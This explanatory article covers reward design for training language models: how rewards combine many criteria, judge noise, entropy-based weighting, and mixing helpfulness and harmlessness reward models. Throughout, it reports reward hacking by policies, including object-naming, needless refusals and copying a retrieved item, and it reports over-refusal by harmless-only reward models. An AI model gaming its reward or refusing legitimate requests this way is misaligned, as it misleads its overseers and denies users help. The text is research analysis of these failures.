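# Task-Driven and Multi-Dimensional Reward Design: When More Criteria Help or Hurt Alignment

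## How a reward comes to have many criteria, and what the dispute is about

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing (pretraining). The model can then continue almost any document plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true or safe. Post-training then changes which continuations the model is likely to produce, and much of it uses rewards. The model answers the same prompt several times, some procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers resembling the high scorers become more probable.

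Reward design means deciding what the reward, a number, should measure. It is a central problem of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people want, because the algorithm has no other information about which answers are good. Developers usually want several things from an answer at once, so the reward is often a total of separate scores for criteria such as correctness, clarity, safety and length. Researchers disagree about how many criteria to include.

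### From a sampled answer to an update

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes a loop with three steps. The model in training goes by the name of policy, since one can see it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The loop samples answers from the policy (rollouts), scores them, and then changes the policy's parameters θ according to

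$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $a$ after prompt $s$, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Ψ is a score for how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself. Then the loop starts again with fresh samples from the changed policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that every update changes the answers collected in the next round, so a mistake in the scoring can affect everything learned afterwards.

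### Where the scores come from

For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair records such a choice: a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i / (p_i + p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where σ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the book, derives the training loss from there:

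$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

In this formula, θ stands for the parameters of a second model, the reward model, which takes an answer and outputs one number. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the order is reversed, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

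A reward model of this kind outputs a single number, but that number combines many criteria. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the way the interface framed the comparison. All of these affect the number, but nobody can see them or set their weights.

Other sources of reward make the criteria explicit. The simplest is a rule that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward combined two such rules with equal weight. One checked the final answer against the known solution, or ran the code against test cases, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this part of the training because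 it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Human or machine annotators can also rate one answer on several named attributes, each on its own scale. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings by regression, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss trains it only to predict which of two answers is preferred. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proposes training with both objectives.

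The most recent form is the rubric, a written list of checks that a judge, usually another language model, applies to an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it as a set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ for a given prompt, each naming something to assess and possibly describing levels of performance. Some rubrics apply to every prompt, and others suit only one. Rubrics are appealing partly because a developer can see from the score which item an answer failed, and can change that item.

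All these scores have to become one number before the update. The usual way is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K$$

where $r_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ its weight.

### A mathematics assistant

The reward for an assistant that solves mathematics problems might combine four criteria. A program checks whether the final answer matches the known one (accuracy) and whether it is in a box (format). A judge model rates how easily a student could follow the steps (clarity), and a word count determines the score for concision. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

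To decide which rollouts to reinforce, many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from DeepSeek's earlier work. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt (DeepSeek-R1 used 16) and gives each an advantage, which takes the place of Ψ above:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The table gives the advantages of four rollouts with invented scores, first with all four criteria weighted 0.25, then with accuracy weighted 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each.

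| Rollout | Accuracy | Clarity | Concision | Format | R, equal weights | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, accuracy at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, clear, long | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.750 | +1 | +1.08 |
| B: right, muddled, long | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.625 | −1 | +0.91 |
| C: wrong, clear, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | +1 | −0.91 |
| D: wrong, fairly clear, short | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 | −1 | −1.08 |

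With equal weights, the update reinforces a wrong solution exactly as strongly as the best correct one and discourages another correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) warns that when all criteria have the same weight, several minor ones can together outweigh the essential one. Better weights fix the ranking in this example, so it is not by itself an argument against using four criteria. But it shows that the number of criteria and their weights are hard to discuss separately.

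Two features of the formula matter for what follows. Since the group's average is itself a weighted sum, a rollout's lead over the average splits up by criterion:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \sum_k w_k \,(r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k)$$

A criterion's effect on training therefore depends on its weight and on how much the rollouts differ on it. All four rollouts got full marks for format, so format contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The other feature is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four rollouts were correct, clear and well formatted, and differed only slightly in concision. The division would turn that slight difference into advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. Some researchers drop the division because, as Lambert explains, it favours prompts on which the rollouts nearly agree. But dropping it also gives less weight to hard prompts where only one or two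 rollouts find the answer, and the model may learn the most from those prompts.

### Two ways to choose the criteria

DeepSeek added criteria to the reward when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. Later in R1's training, it added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts, to move the model closer to human preferences. The reward was then the sum of a reasoning part, a general part and a language part. Developers added the language criterion to correct a fault they had seen, whereas helpfulness and safety are qualities one would want from any assistant.

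A targeted, or task-driven, reward consists of criteria that its designers chose because they saw the policy fail on them. A broad, or multi-dimensional, reward is meant to cover many qualities, whether or not the policy currently fails on them. Suppose the mathematics assistant writes short, tidy solutions in the right format but too often gets the answer wrong. A targeted reward would score accuracy and perhaps nothing else, while a broad one would keep all four criteria and might add more.

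*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares alignment to medicine, with feedback on the model's outputs as the diagnosis, the reward as the prescription and training as the treatment. The comparison suggests targeted design, since no doctor prescribes for every organ, but Ji and colleagues do not draw that conclusion and count the move to richer, multi-dimensional feedback as progress. Some recent methods come close to making targeted design a procedure. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a judge model uses the existing rubric to compare two answers from the policy. The rubric stays as it is if any item already tells the answers apart or catches one of the failures the judge can observe. The judge may add at most two criteria if the rubric misses every observed failure, and it is instructed to add none when in doubt. *CompoWorld* (2026) keeps the same criteria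 but gives a requirement more weight the fewer rollouts meet it. Its analysis also shows a limit to targeting failures: a requirement that every rollout fails produces no gradient, for the same reason that format produced none above, so the policy must sometimes succeed before the reward can reinforce success.

### The argument for fewer criteria, and the reply

No single paper seems to make the whole case for targeted rewards, but papers that defend parts of it together give roughly the following argument. GRPO reinforces whatever separates the rollouts in a group, so every criterion on which they differ affects the update. Criteria unrelated to the policy's failing can outweigh the one that matters, as *Not All Criteria Matter* describes for equal weights. Each further criterion also needs a judge, and the judge's mistakes can teach the policy the wrong behavior. A criterion that does not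 address a failing therefore adds these risks with no obvious benefit.

The argument's conclusion can be stated in a strong or a weak form. The strong form holds that criteria beyond the observed failing usually lower the quality of the trained model. This is a bold empirical generalisation, and none of the works named so far defends it. Supporting it would require training the same policy with and without the extra criteria, many times and on different tasks, and assessing the answers by a standard outside the reward. The weak form holds only that each criterion must be shown to add something the others do not. It allows a list of forty items if all forty pass that test, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* applies a similar test to every item it adds.

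Defenders of broad rewards argue that a policy trained to score well will sacrifice any quality the score ignores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces much reward hacking to rewards that are "too compressed", which lets a policy score highly by shallow means. It recommends adding dimensions because each one rules out some of those means. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reaches a similar view. If the true value of an answer is a function of many hidden criteria, the best model of that value needs all of them, so a designer should try to elicit them all. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) adds a statistical argument. Judges are noisy, but if their errors on $M$ equally weighted criteria are independent and of similar size, averaging reduces the variance of the total score to about $1/M$ of the variance for a single criterion. On this view, a long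 rubric is more trustworthy than a short one and also gives finer gradations than a right-or-wrong score.

A defender of breadth can accept the weak form, so the two sides are closer than they look. They disagree about what to do by default with a criterion whose value nobody has tested. One side leaves it out until somebody shows a failing that it would catch, and the other includes it until somebody shows that it does harm. The wiser default depends on which error is worse, and Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes a drawback on each side. Collapsing many values into one score loses the nuances between them, while keeping many objectives apart makes training slower to converge and less stable.

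*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that breaking quality down into criteria is the easy part, and that "recomposing criteria into quality is where rubric rewards fail". If so, the dispute over how many criteria to use is misplaced, and a designer should look for a better way to combine them than a weighted sum.

### Lists that only look thorough

Critics of broad rewards object to lists of criteria that are superficially comprehensive, not to long lists in general. A superficially comprehensive list names many criteria, but they are redundant, unreliable, already satisfied, or unrelated to the policy's failings. The list for the mathematics assistant can have all four problems.

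If "explains each step" and "easy to follow" are added to a rubric that already has clarity, the rubric rewards one property three times and unintentionally triples its weight. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, lists redundant terms among the common pitfalls. It proposes mapping which measurements cause which others and keeping the subset that is easiest to measure and accounts for the rest. Redundancy also weakens the statistical argument for using many criteria, because errors that occur together do not average out. A judge that misreads a muddled proof as clear will probably misread it on all three items.

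An item such as "the solution is elegant" is unreliable for a simpler reason, because different readings of it give different scores. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that ambiguous wording makes the judge a source of noise. Judges can also err consistently in one direction. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge passes an answer that lacks what the criterion requires. If the assistant states a theorem without checking its conditions, and the judge ticks "checks the conditions" anyway, that rollout gets the same credit as one that checked them. If this happens often, training will reinforce stating theorems without checking their conditions.

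Format is the criterion that is already satisfied. When every rollout in a group gets full marks for format, standard GRPO cancels its effect completely. Subtracting the average removes the format score, and dividing by the standard deviation makes up for the weight that format took from the other criteria. Without the division, that weight is lost and the whole update shrinks. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, drops criteria that nearly every rollout passes. It also assumes that a criterion that rarely separates rollouts probably restates another, which seems hasty, since a criterion can be both unique and easy.

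Concision is distinct from the other criteria, word count measures it reliably, and the rollouts differ on it considerably. But rewarding it doesn't address the assistant's failing, which is getting its sums wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends criteria that cover what the task requires and avoid rewarding irrelevant properties. Both schools could accept this and still disagree about whether concision is relevant, since a student reading the solution may well care about it.

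*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for why such lists look thorough. A rubric writer can easily list the facts, warnings and layout that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Lists therefore tend to gain more criteria for what to include than for flaws to avoid. Someone who counts the items sees diligence but not the missing criteria.

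Whether a list deserves the label can also change during training. *CriPO* (2026) keeps its rubrics fixed but acknowledges that criteria which were informative early on may become less useful as the policy improves, while new weaknesses appear that no item covers. If the assistant's answers become reliably correct but too terse for students to follow, they will now satisfy the accuracy criterion but fail on clarity.

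## When an extra criterion adds little information

Scoring an answer on five criteria may yield fewer than five pieces of information. A judge who likes an answer may mark it up on every criterion, so that the five scores are one score repeated. A criterion may also be so vague that its score is close to random. The averaging argument for long rubrics in *Rubric-Grounded RL* holds only if every score tracks quality to some degree and the errors are independent.

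### Noise and shared errors

Let $Q$ be the true quality of an answer, on a scale where its variance across answers is 1. The correlation between a reward and $Q$ is 1 if the reward tracks quality perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose one criterion measures $Q$ exactly, and a designer adds $m$ criteria that are pure noise, each with variance 1 and independent of everything else. The sum then has a variance of $m+1$, of which quality supplies only 1, and the correlation is

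$$\text{corr}(R, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m+1}}$$

Adding four such criteria lowers the correlation between reward and quality from 1 to 0.45. If all the quantities follow a normal distribution, the better of two answers then gets the higher reward about 65% of the time, down from 100% with the single criterion. In GRPO, the noise also increases the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by, so for a large group of rollouts, the part of each advantage that comes from quality shrinks to 45% of its former size.

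This example favours short lists because the designer started with a perfect criterion. Usually every score is imperfect. Suppose each of $k$ scores equals $Q$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Averaging them preserves $Q$ and cuts the noise variance to $1/k$, so the average's correlation with $Q$ is $\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$, which rises from 0.71 for one score to 0.91 for five.

Now suppose that half of the noise variance is common to all the scores, perhaps because the same judge misreads the answer in the same way each time. Averaging removes only the other half:

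$$\text{corr}(R, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2k}}}$$

Five scores now reach only 0.79, and no number of them exceeds 0.82.

| Number of scores | One exact, the rest noise | All noisy, errors independent | All noisy, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |

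Averaging two scores with independent errors is as accurate as averaging an unlimited number of scores that share half their error. A designer with a ten-item rubric and one judge might therefore gain more from adding a second judge of a different kind than from adding ten more items.

The calculation gives every score the same weight. If each of the four noise criteria had a quarter of the weight of the exact one, the correlation would be 0.89, and at weight zero it would be 1 again. In principle, then, the right weights can keep any criterion from doing harm, but it is hard to find out which criteria are noise and which repeat each other.

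### One impression behind several scores

A rater's general impression of a person affects the ratings of separate traits, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work on it from 1920 and 1981. In the paper's main experiments, the judge receives one criterion at a time, to keep the score on one from affecting the next. Giving the judge the whole rubric at once takes fewer calls.

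Language models also seem to confuse the criteria. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, sorted the usual criteria for generated text into 11 aspects and devised 18 ways of altering a text, each aimed at one aspect. A judge that kept the criteria apart would lower only the score for the damaged aspect, but the models they tested confused them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites this study and a later one as evidence that the level of detail in a judge's instructions has little effect on its performance. If so, defining clarity more carefully may not stop a judge from scoring general quality instead.

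Human ratings also overlap a great deal. In *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, coherence at 0.50, complexity at 0.18 and verbosity at 0.06. The correctness score therefore adds very little information to the helpfulness score. The verbosity score adds more, but that information isn't necessarily useful. If a designer wants only helpful answers, a verbosity score behaves almost exactly like the noise criteria in the calculation above.

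These overlaps also depend on which answers people are rating. In the earlier HelpSteer dataset, whose answers came from a weaker model, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends on factual accuracy.

That explanation is plausible, but a halo would also produce a correlation of 0.94. In the calculation with half-shared noise, any two scores correlate at 0.75, as do scores with smaller, fully independent errors of variance ⅓. Yet the average of five scores correlates with quality at 0.79 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Someone who sees only the scores needs an outside measure of quality to tell which case applies.

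*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of model judges on student essays, tries to separate the two by computing a residual halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's trait scores after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality. The residual halo averaged 0.26 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, while the raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so much of the raw overlap reflects real differences between essays. But the residual figures depend heavily on which raters the statistical model includes. The same human raters had a residual halo between 0 and 0.26 when it included only humans, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the model judges. Halo in model judges seems to be real, but its size is still unknown, as is whether it is worse than in people.

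Shared error is easier to demonstrate between two judges than between two criteria. Gehrmann asked language models whether the source article supported a given summary, and their verdicts matched human labels 70 to 74% of the time. Two reasoning models from different companies gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries. With independent errors, they would have agreed on only about 60%. Since exactly one judge is wrong when two disagree on a yes-or-no question, these rates imply that both models were wrong on about 22% of the summaries, which is roughly four fifths of each model's errors. Some of these may be mistakes in the human labels, since human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Still, if models from different companies share this many errors, there is little reason to expect independent errors from a single model that judges the same answer five times, each time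 on a different criterion.

### Scores that are close to random

A criterion can also add nothing because raters do not know how to apply it. In *HelpSteer2*, the annotators' initial agreement on coherence was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Helpfulness and correctness started at about 0.47. Nvidia clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and eventually excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement then rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. One filter removed answers whose helpfulness annotators strongly disagreed about, which inflates the final figures. Coherence was also at a disadvantage because its scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, leaving little variation to agree about.

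Model judges have a similar problem with safety criteria. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they agree fairly well on criteria tied to something visible in the text, such as whether the answer is a refusal, and much less on others. The percentage of answers on which judges agree can hide this, because two judges who each label 95% of answers "safe" at random will still agree about 90% of the time.

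### ENCORE: weighting rules by their entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a way to recognise unreliable criteria without human labels. They used GPT-4 to help select ten safety rules from a pool of 100, such as "The response should respect intellectual property rights." They took about 70,000 pairs of answers from two public datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The language model Llama 3 70B rated every answer from 0 to 1 on every rule.

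They then computed two numbers for each rule. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rule gave the higher rating to the answer that people preferred. Entropy measures how widely the rule's ratings spread:

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers rated $z$ under rule $k$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

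Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on the two combined. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), reports the same test with a smaller rating model on 170,000 examples, with correlations of −0.94 for the ten rules and −0.89 for twenty. Each correlation rests on only ten or twenty points. The rule "The response should condemn violence" stood out for its high entropy, perhaps because most answers have nothing to do with violence and the rating model had no basis for a score.

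ENCORE turns the finding into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ sets how severely the formula penalises entropy. At the default of τ = 2, the penalty is mild. A rule whose ratings were spread evenly over eleven values would still have 30% of the weight of a rule whose ratings never changed.

Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose one learns the weights by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs. The gradient for one weight is

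$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i D_i \,\big[\phi_k(y_A^{(i)}) - \phi_k(y_B^{(i)})\big]$$

where $\phi_k$ is the rating under rule $k$, and $D_i$, which never exceeds 1 in size, reflects how badly the combined reward currently does on pair $i$. If the rule's ratings are unrelated to which answer people preferred, the positive and negative terms cancel over many pairs. The gradient stays near zero, and a weight that starts near zero remains there.

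The argument is sound for rules that carry no information, but it does not show that high entropy means no information. The theorem defines a maximally entropic rule as one that does not rate better answers higher. Yet a rule that spread answers evenly from 0 to 1 in the exact order of their quality would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule that gave every answer a 1 would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight, although its ratings would not distinguish between any two answers. The earlier version of the paper says constant ratings are unlikely and might reflect justified confidence that every answer complies. Entropy is therefore a heuristic that worked on these datasets. It is also computed for each rule separately, so it cannot detect redundancy. The ten rules include one against derogatory language, one against insults based on ethnicity, gender or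 religion, and one against stereotypes, and these probably overlap.

To test the weights, the researchers trained a reward model with one output per rule. They measured how often the weighted sum of these outputs ranked the better answer first on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The table gives the results for two starting models.

| How the ten rules were combined | Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) |
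|---|---|---|
| One rule, chosen at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Average of the five lowest-entropy rules | 87.3% | – |
| ENCORE weights | 88.5% | 83.1% |

With the first starting model, ten equally weighted rules beat a random single rule by nine points, as the averaging argument predicts. With the second, they did no better than a single rule. The ENCORE weights came out ahead both times. Dropping the five rules with the highest entropy also beat keeping all ten at equal weight, but keeping all ten with ENCORE's weights was better still, so even the worse rules seem to contain a little information. (How to choose which criteria to keep is the subject of a later section.)

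With the first starting model, most of the average gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks. That task tests requests that a model should decline, and accuracy on it rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward models, so the results don't show whether the better weights would lead to a safer assistant.

### What reward models represent

An ordinary reward model doesn't score each criterion separately. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the model's internal representation of an answer, which is the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they froze the reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from the representation.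 If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about that criterion.

No reward model ranked high on all six. The best on average, an 8-billion-parameter model, reached 79.6% with two labels per task and 67.0% with three. Wang and colleagues' baseline, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is a chat model of the same size and reached 75.2% and 62.0%. Training on preferences therefore seems to add only a few points to what a language model already represents.

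With two labels, five of the sixteen models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Classifiers that always predicted the most common label would produce such ties. If that happened here, a high score on complexity would be no evidence that the reward model represents complexity at all.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probes predict the results of training. They built ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, then trained a policy with each. The probe score for every criterion correlated above 0.8 with the benchmark's automatic estimate of how often people would prefer the trained policy's answers. This supports the probes as a general measure of reward-model quality. But more data probably improved all six criteria together, so the result does not show that improving the representation of one criterion,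 such as coherence, improves the answers on that criterion specifically.

### A visual check that made training worse

The noise discussed so far has been random. If a score's errors are unrelated to the answer, they reinforce every kind of answer equally often and cancel out over many rollouts, so they slow learning without biasing it. Errors that depend on an answer's wording are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce that wording.

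Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of reinforcement learning operations, point to an experiment in which this seems to have happened. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that take an image and a question, and that should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. They built up the reward in three stages:

- The first reward depended mainly on whether the model refused or answered, given the known risk of the request.
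- The second also rewarded words that appear in a reference answer.
- The third added a check for visual evidence. A larger model had listed the things visible in each image, 19 on average, and the reward rose with the share of them that the answer mentioned. It fell with the share of content words found neither in that list nor in the reference answer.

A separate, much larger model then judged how many of the trained policy's answers showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals or generic text not based on the image.

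| Policy size (parameters) | Refuse or answer only | With reference words | With visual evidence by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The second reward reduced hacking at every size, and the visual check then undid part of the gain at every size. The formula for the evidence score suggests why:

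$$e(y) = 1.5 \sqrt{\frac{|C(y) \cap E|}{|E|}}$$

$C(y)$ is the set of content words in the answer, and $E$ is the list for the image. An answer that names 4 of 19 listed items earns 46% of the maximum, even if everything it says about them is false. A correct answer loses points if it uses unusual words. The check rewards naming objects, which a policy can do without understanding the picture.

In a second experiment, on questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word lists with a model judge that checked the answer's claims against the image. They instructed the judge not to count a stock refusal that merely lists objects. Here the visual criterion lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the check is, not on how much information the reward contains.

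The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. The keyword check and the model judge ran on different tasks, so the task may account for some of the difference. The same model judged the charts during training and hacking afterwards, so a policy trained to satisfy it could be expected to score well. The differences are also small. The main safety test had 320 prompts, so an increase of 2.2 points is about seven answers. The harmful effect of the keyword check is still the better supported half of the conclusion, since it appeared at all four model sizes. For the smallest model, the effect was also larger when the data included ambiguous requests, with hacking rising from 30.6% to 36.7%.

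The change from the first reward to the second complicates the lesson Yao and colleagues draw. Matching words against a reference answer is as crude as matching them against a list of objects, yet adding it came with a large improvement. The policy's main fault was refusing needlessly, and the new check addressed this because a needless refusal contains few of the reference words. The second reward also changed the points for refusing and answering, so the word matching may not explain all of the improvement. Still, it seems a crude check can be worth adding if the easiest way to satisfy it is to fix the policy's main fault.

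Zhang and colleagues cite another case, in which Sun and Kazakov trained a model to answer questions by looking things up in a database of linked facts, and added a reward for answers that contained items it had retrieved. The easiest way to earn that reward was to make one query, copy an item from the result into the answer, and stop.

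## Training one reward model on several criteria

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the output layer of a language model with a small layer called the head, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation $f$ of the prompt and answer. When the reward should cover several criteria, developers have three common designs to choose from:

- They can pool the preference pairs for all criteria and train one network with one head. The proportions of the data then act as the weights.
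- They can put several heads on one network, each predicting the rating of one attribute. The heads share a representation, and somebody has to combine their scores afterwards.
- They can train a separate network for each criterion, which takes more computing.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of chat models, cites earlier findings that the two criteria sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. Meta still trained the safety model on a 90/10 mix of safety and helpfulness data, so the two criteria were not fully separate. Separate models can also differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters and a safety model with 8 billion.

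In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), annotators labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and each set of labels was used to train its own preference model. Policies trained with these two models did significantly better than policies trained on a single preference label. But the two-label runs also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate models.

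### Helpful, harmless and mixed reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, isolated the effect of pooling. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of about 161,000 preference pairs split into a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness part, one on the harmlessness part and one on both, starting from each of six small language models. They did this with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models in total. The table shows how often each kind preferred the right answer, averaged over the base models. XSTest, one of the harmlessness tests, contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones with alarming words.

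| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 helpfulness tasks, average | 51.3% | 43.9% | 50.3% |
| 8 harmlessness tasks, average | 30.5% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| XSTest, refusing is right | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, answering is right | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

Mixing the objectives lowered scores by about one point on helpfulness tasks and ten on harmlessness tasks, compared with the specialist model for each. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the drop to interference between the objectives.

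The two XSTest rows suggest a different interpretation of the ten-point gap. The harmless-only models preferred a refusal almost regardless of the request, and the helpful-only models almost always preferred an answer. Averaged over the two rows, each specialist was right about 52% of the time, close to chance, while the mixed models were right 75% of the time because only they could distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. The mixed models score lower on the harmlessness average because most of its eight tasks favor models that prefer refusals.

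Tanwar and Atanasova also introduce a measure they call behavioural retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpful, harmless and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It reached 0.96 on one test of ordinary instructions but fell to about 0.24 on some adversarial tests, in which the better-looking answer is wrong. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixing preserves coarse abilities but degrades subtler ones.

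The retention measure makes mixing look worse than it is, because it counts every item that either specialist got right, and the specialists often rank answers in opposite orders. On one adversarial test, the helpful-only models were right 21% of the time and the harmless-only models 65%. A mixed model that copied the helpful specialist exactly would have a retention of about 0.24 to 0.32 on that test, and the actual figure was 0.24. The 65% probably doesn't reflect skill, either. On the easiest ordinary pairs, the harmless-only models scored the better answer higher just 18% of the time, and a model that tends to give worse-looking answers higher scores will seem robust on a test where the better-looking answer is wrong.

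Accuracy on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself is better evidence that training on several criteria hurts a reward model. Each specialist was tested on pairs from its own part of the data, and the mixed model was tested on pairs from both parts.

| Base model | Average of the two specialists | Mixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
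| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

Mixing lowered the accuracy of every base model. In the SmolLM2 family, the drop nearly vanished at the largest size, which would be expected if small networks lacked the capacity to learn both objectives. The older GPT-2 family shows no such trend, and three sizes per family provide little evidence for one. Still, the largest SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, is the closest in size of the six to the reward models that developers use, which often have 8 billion or more.

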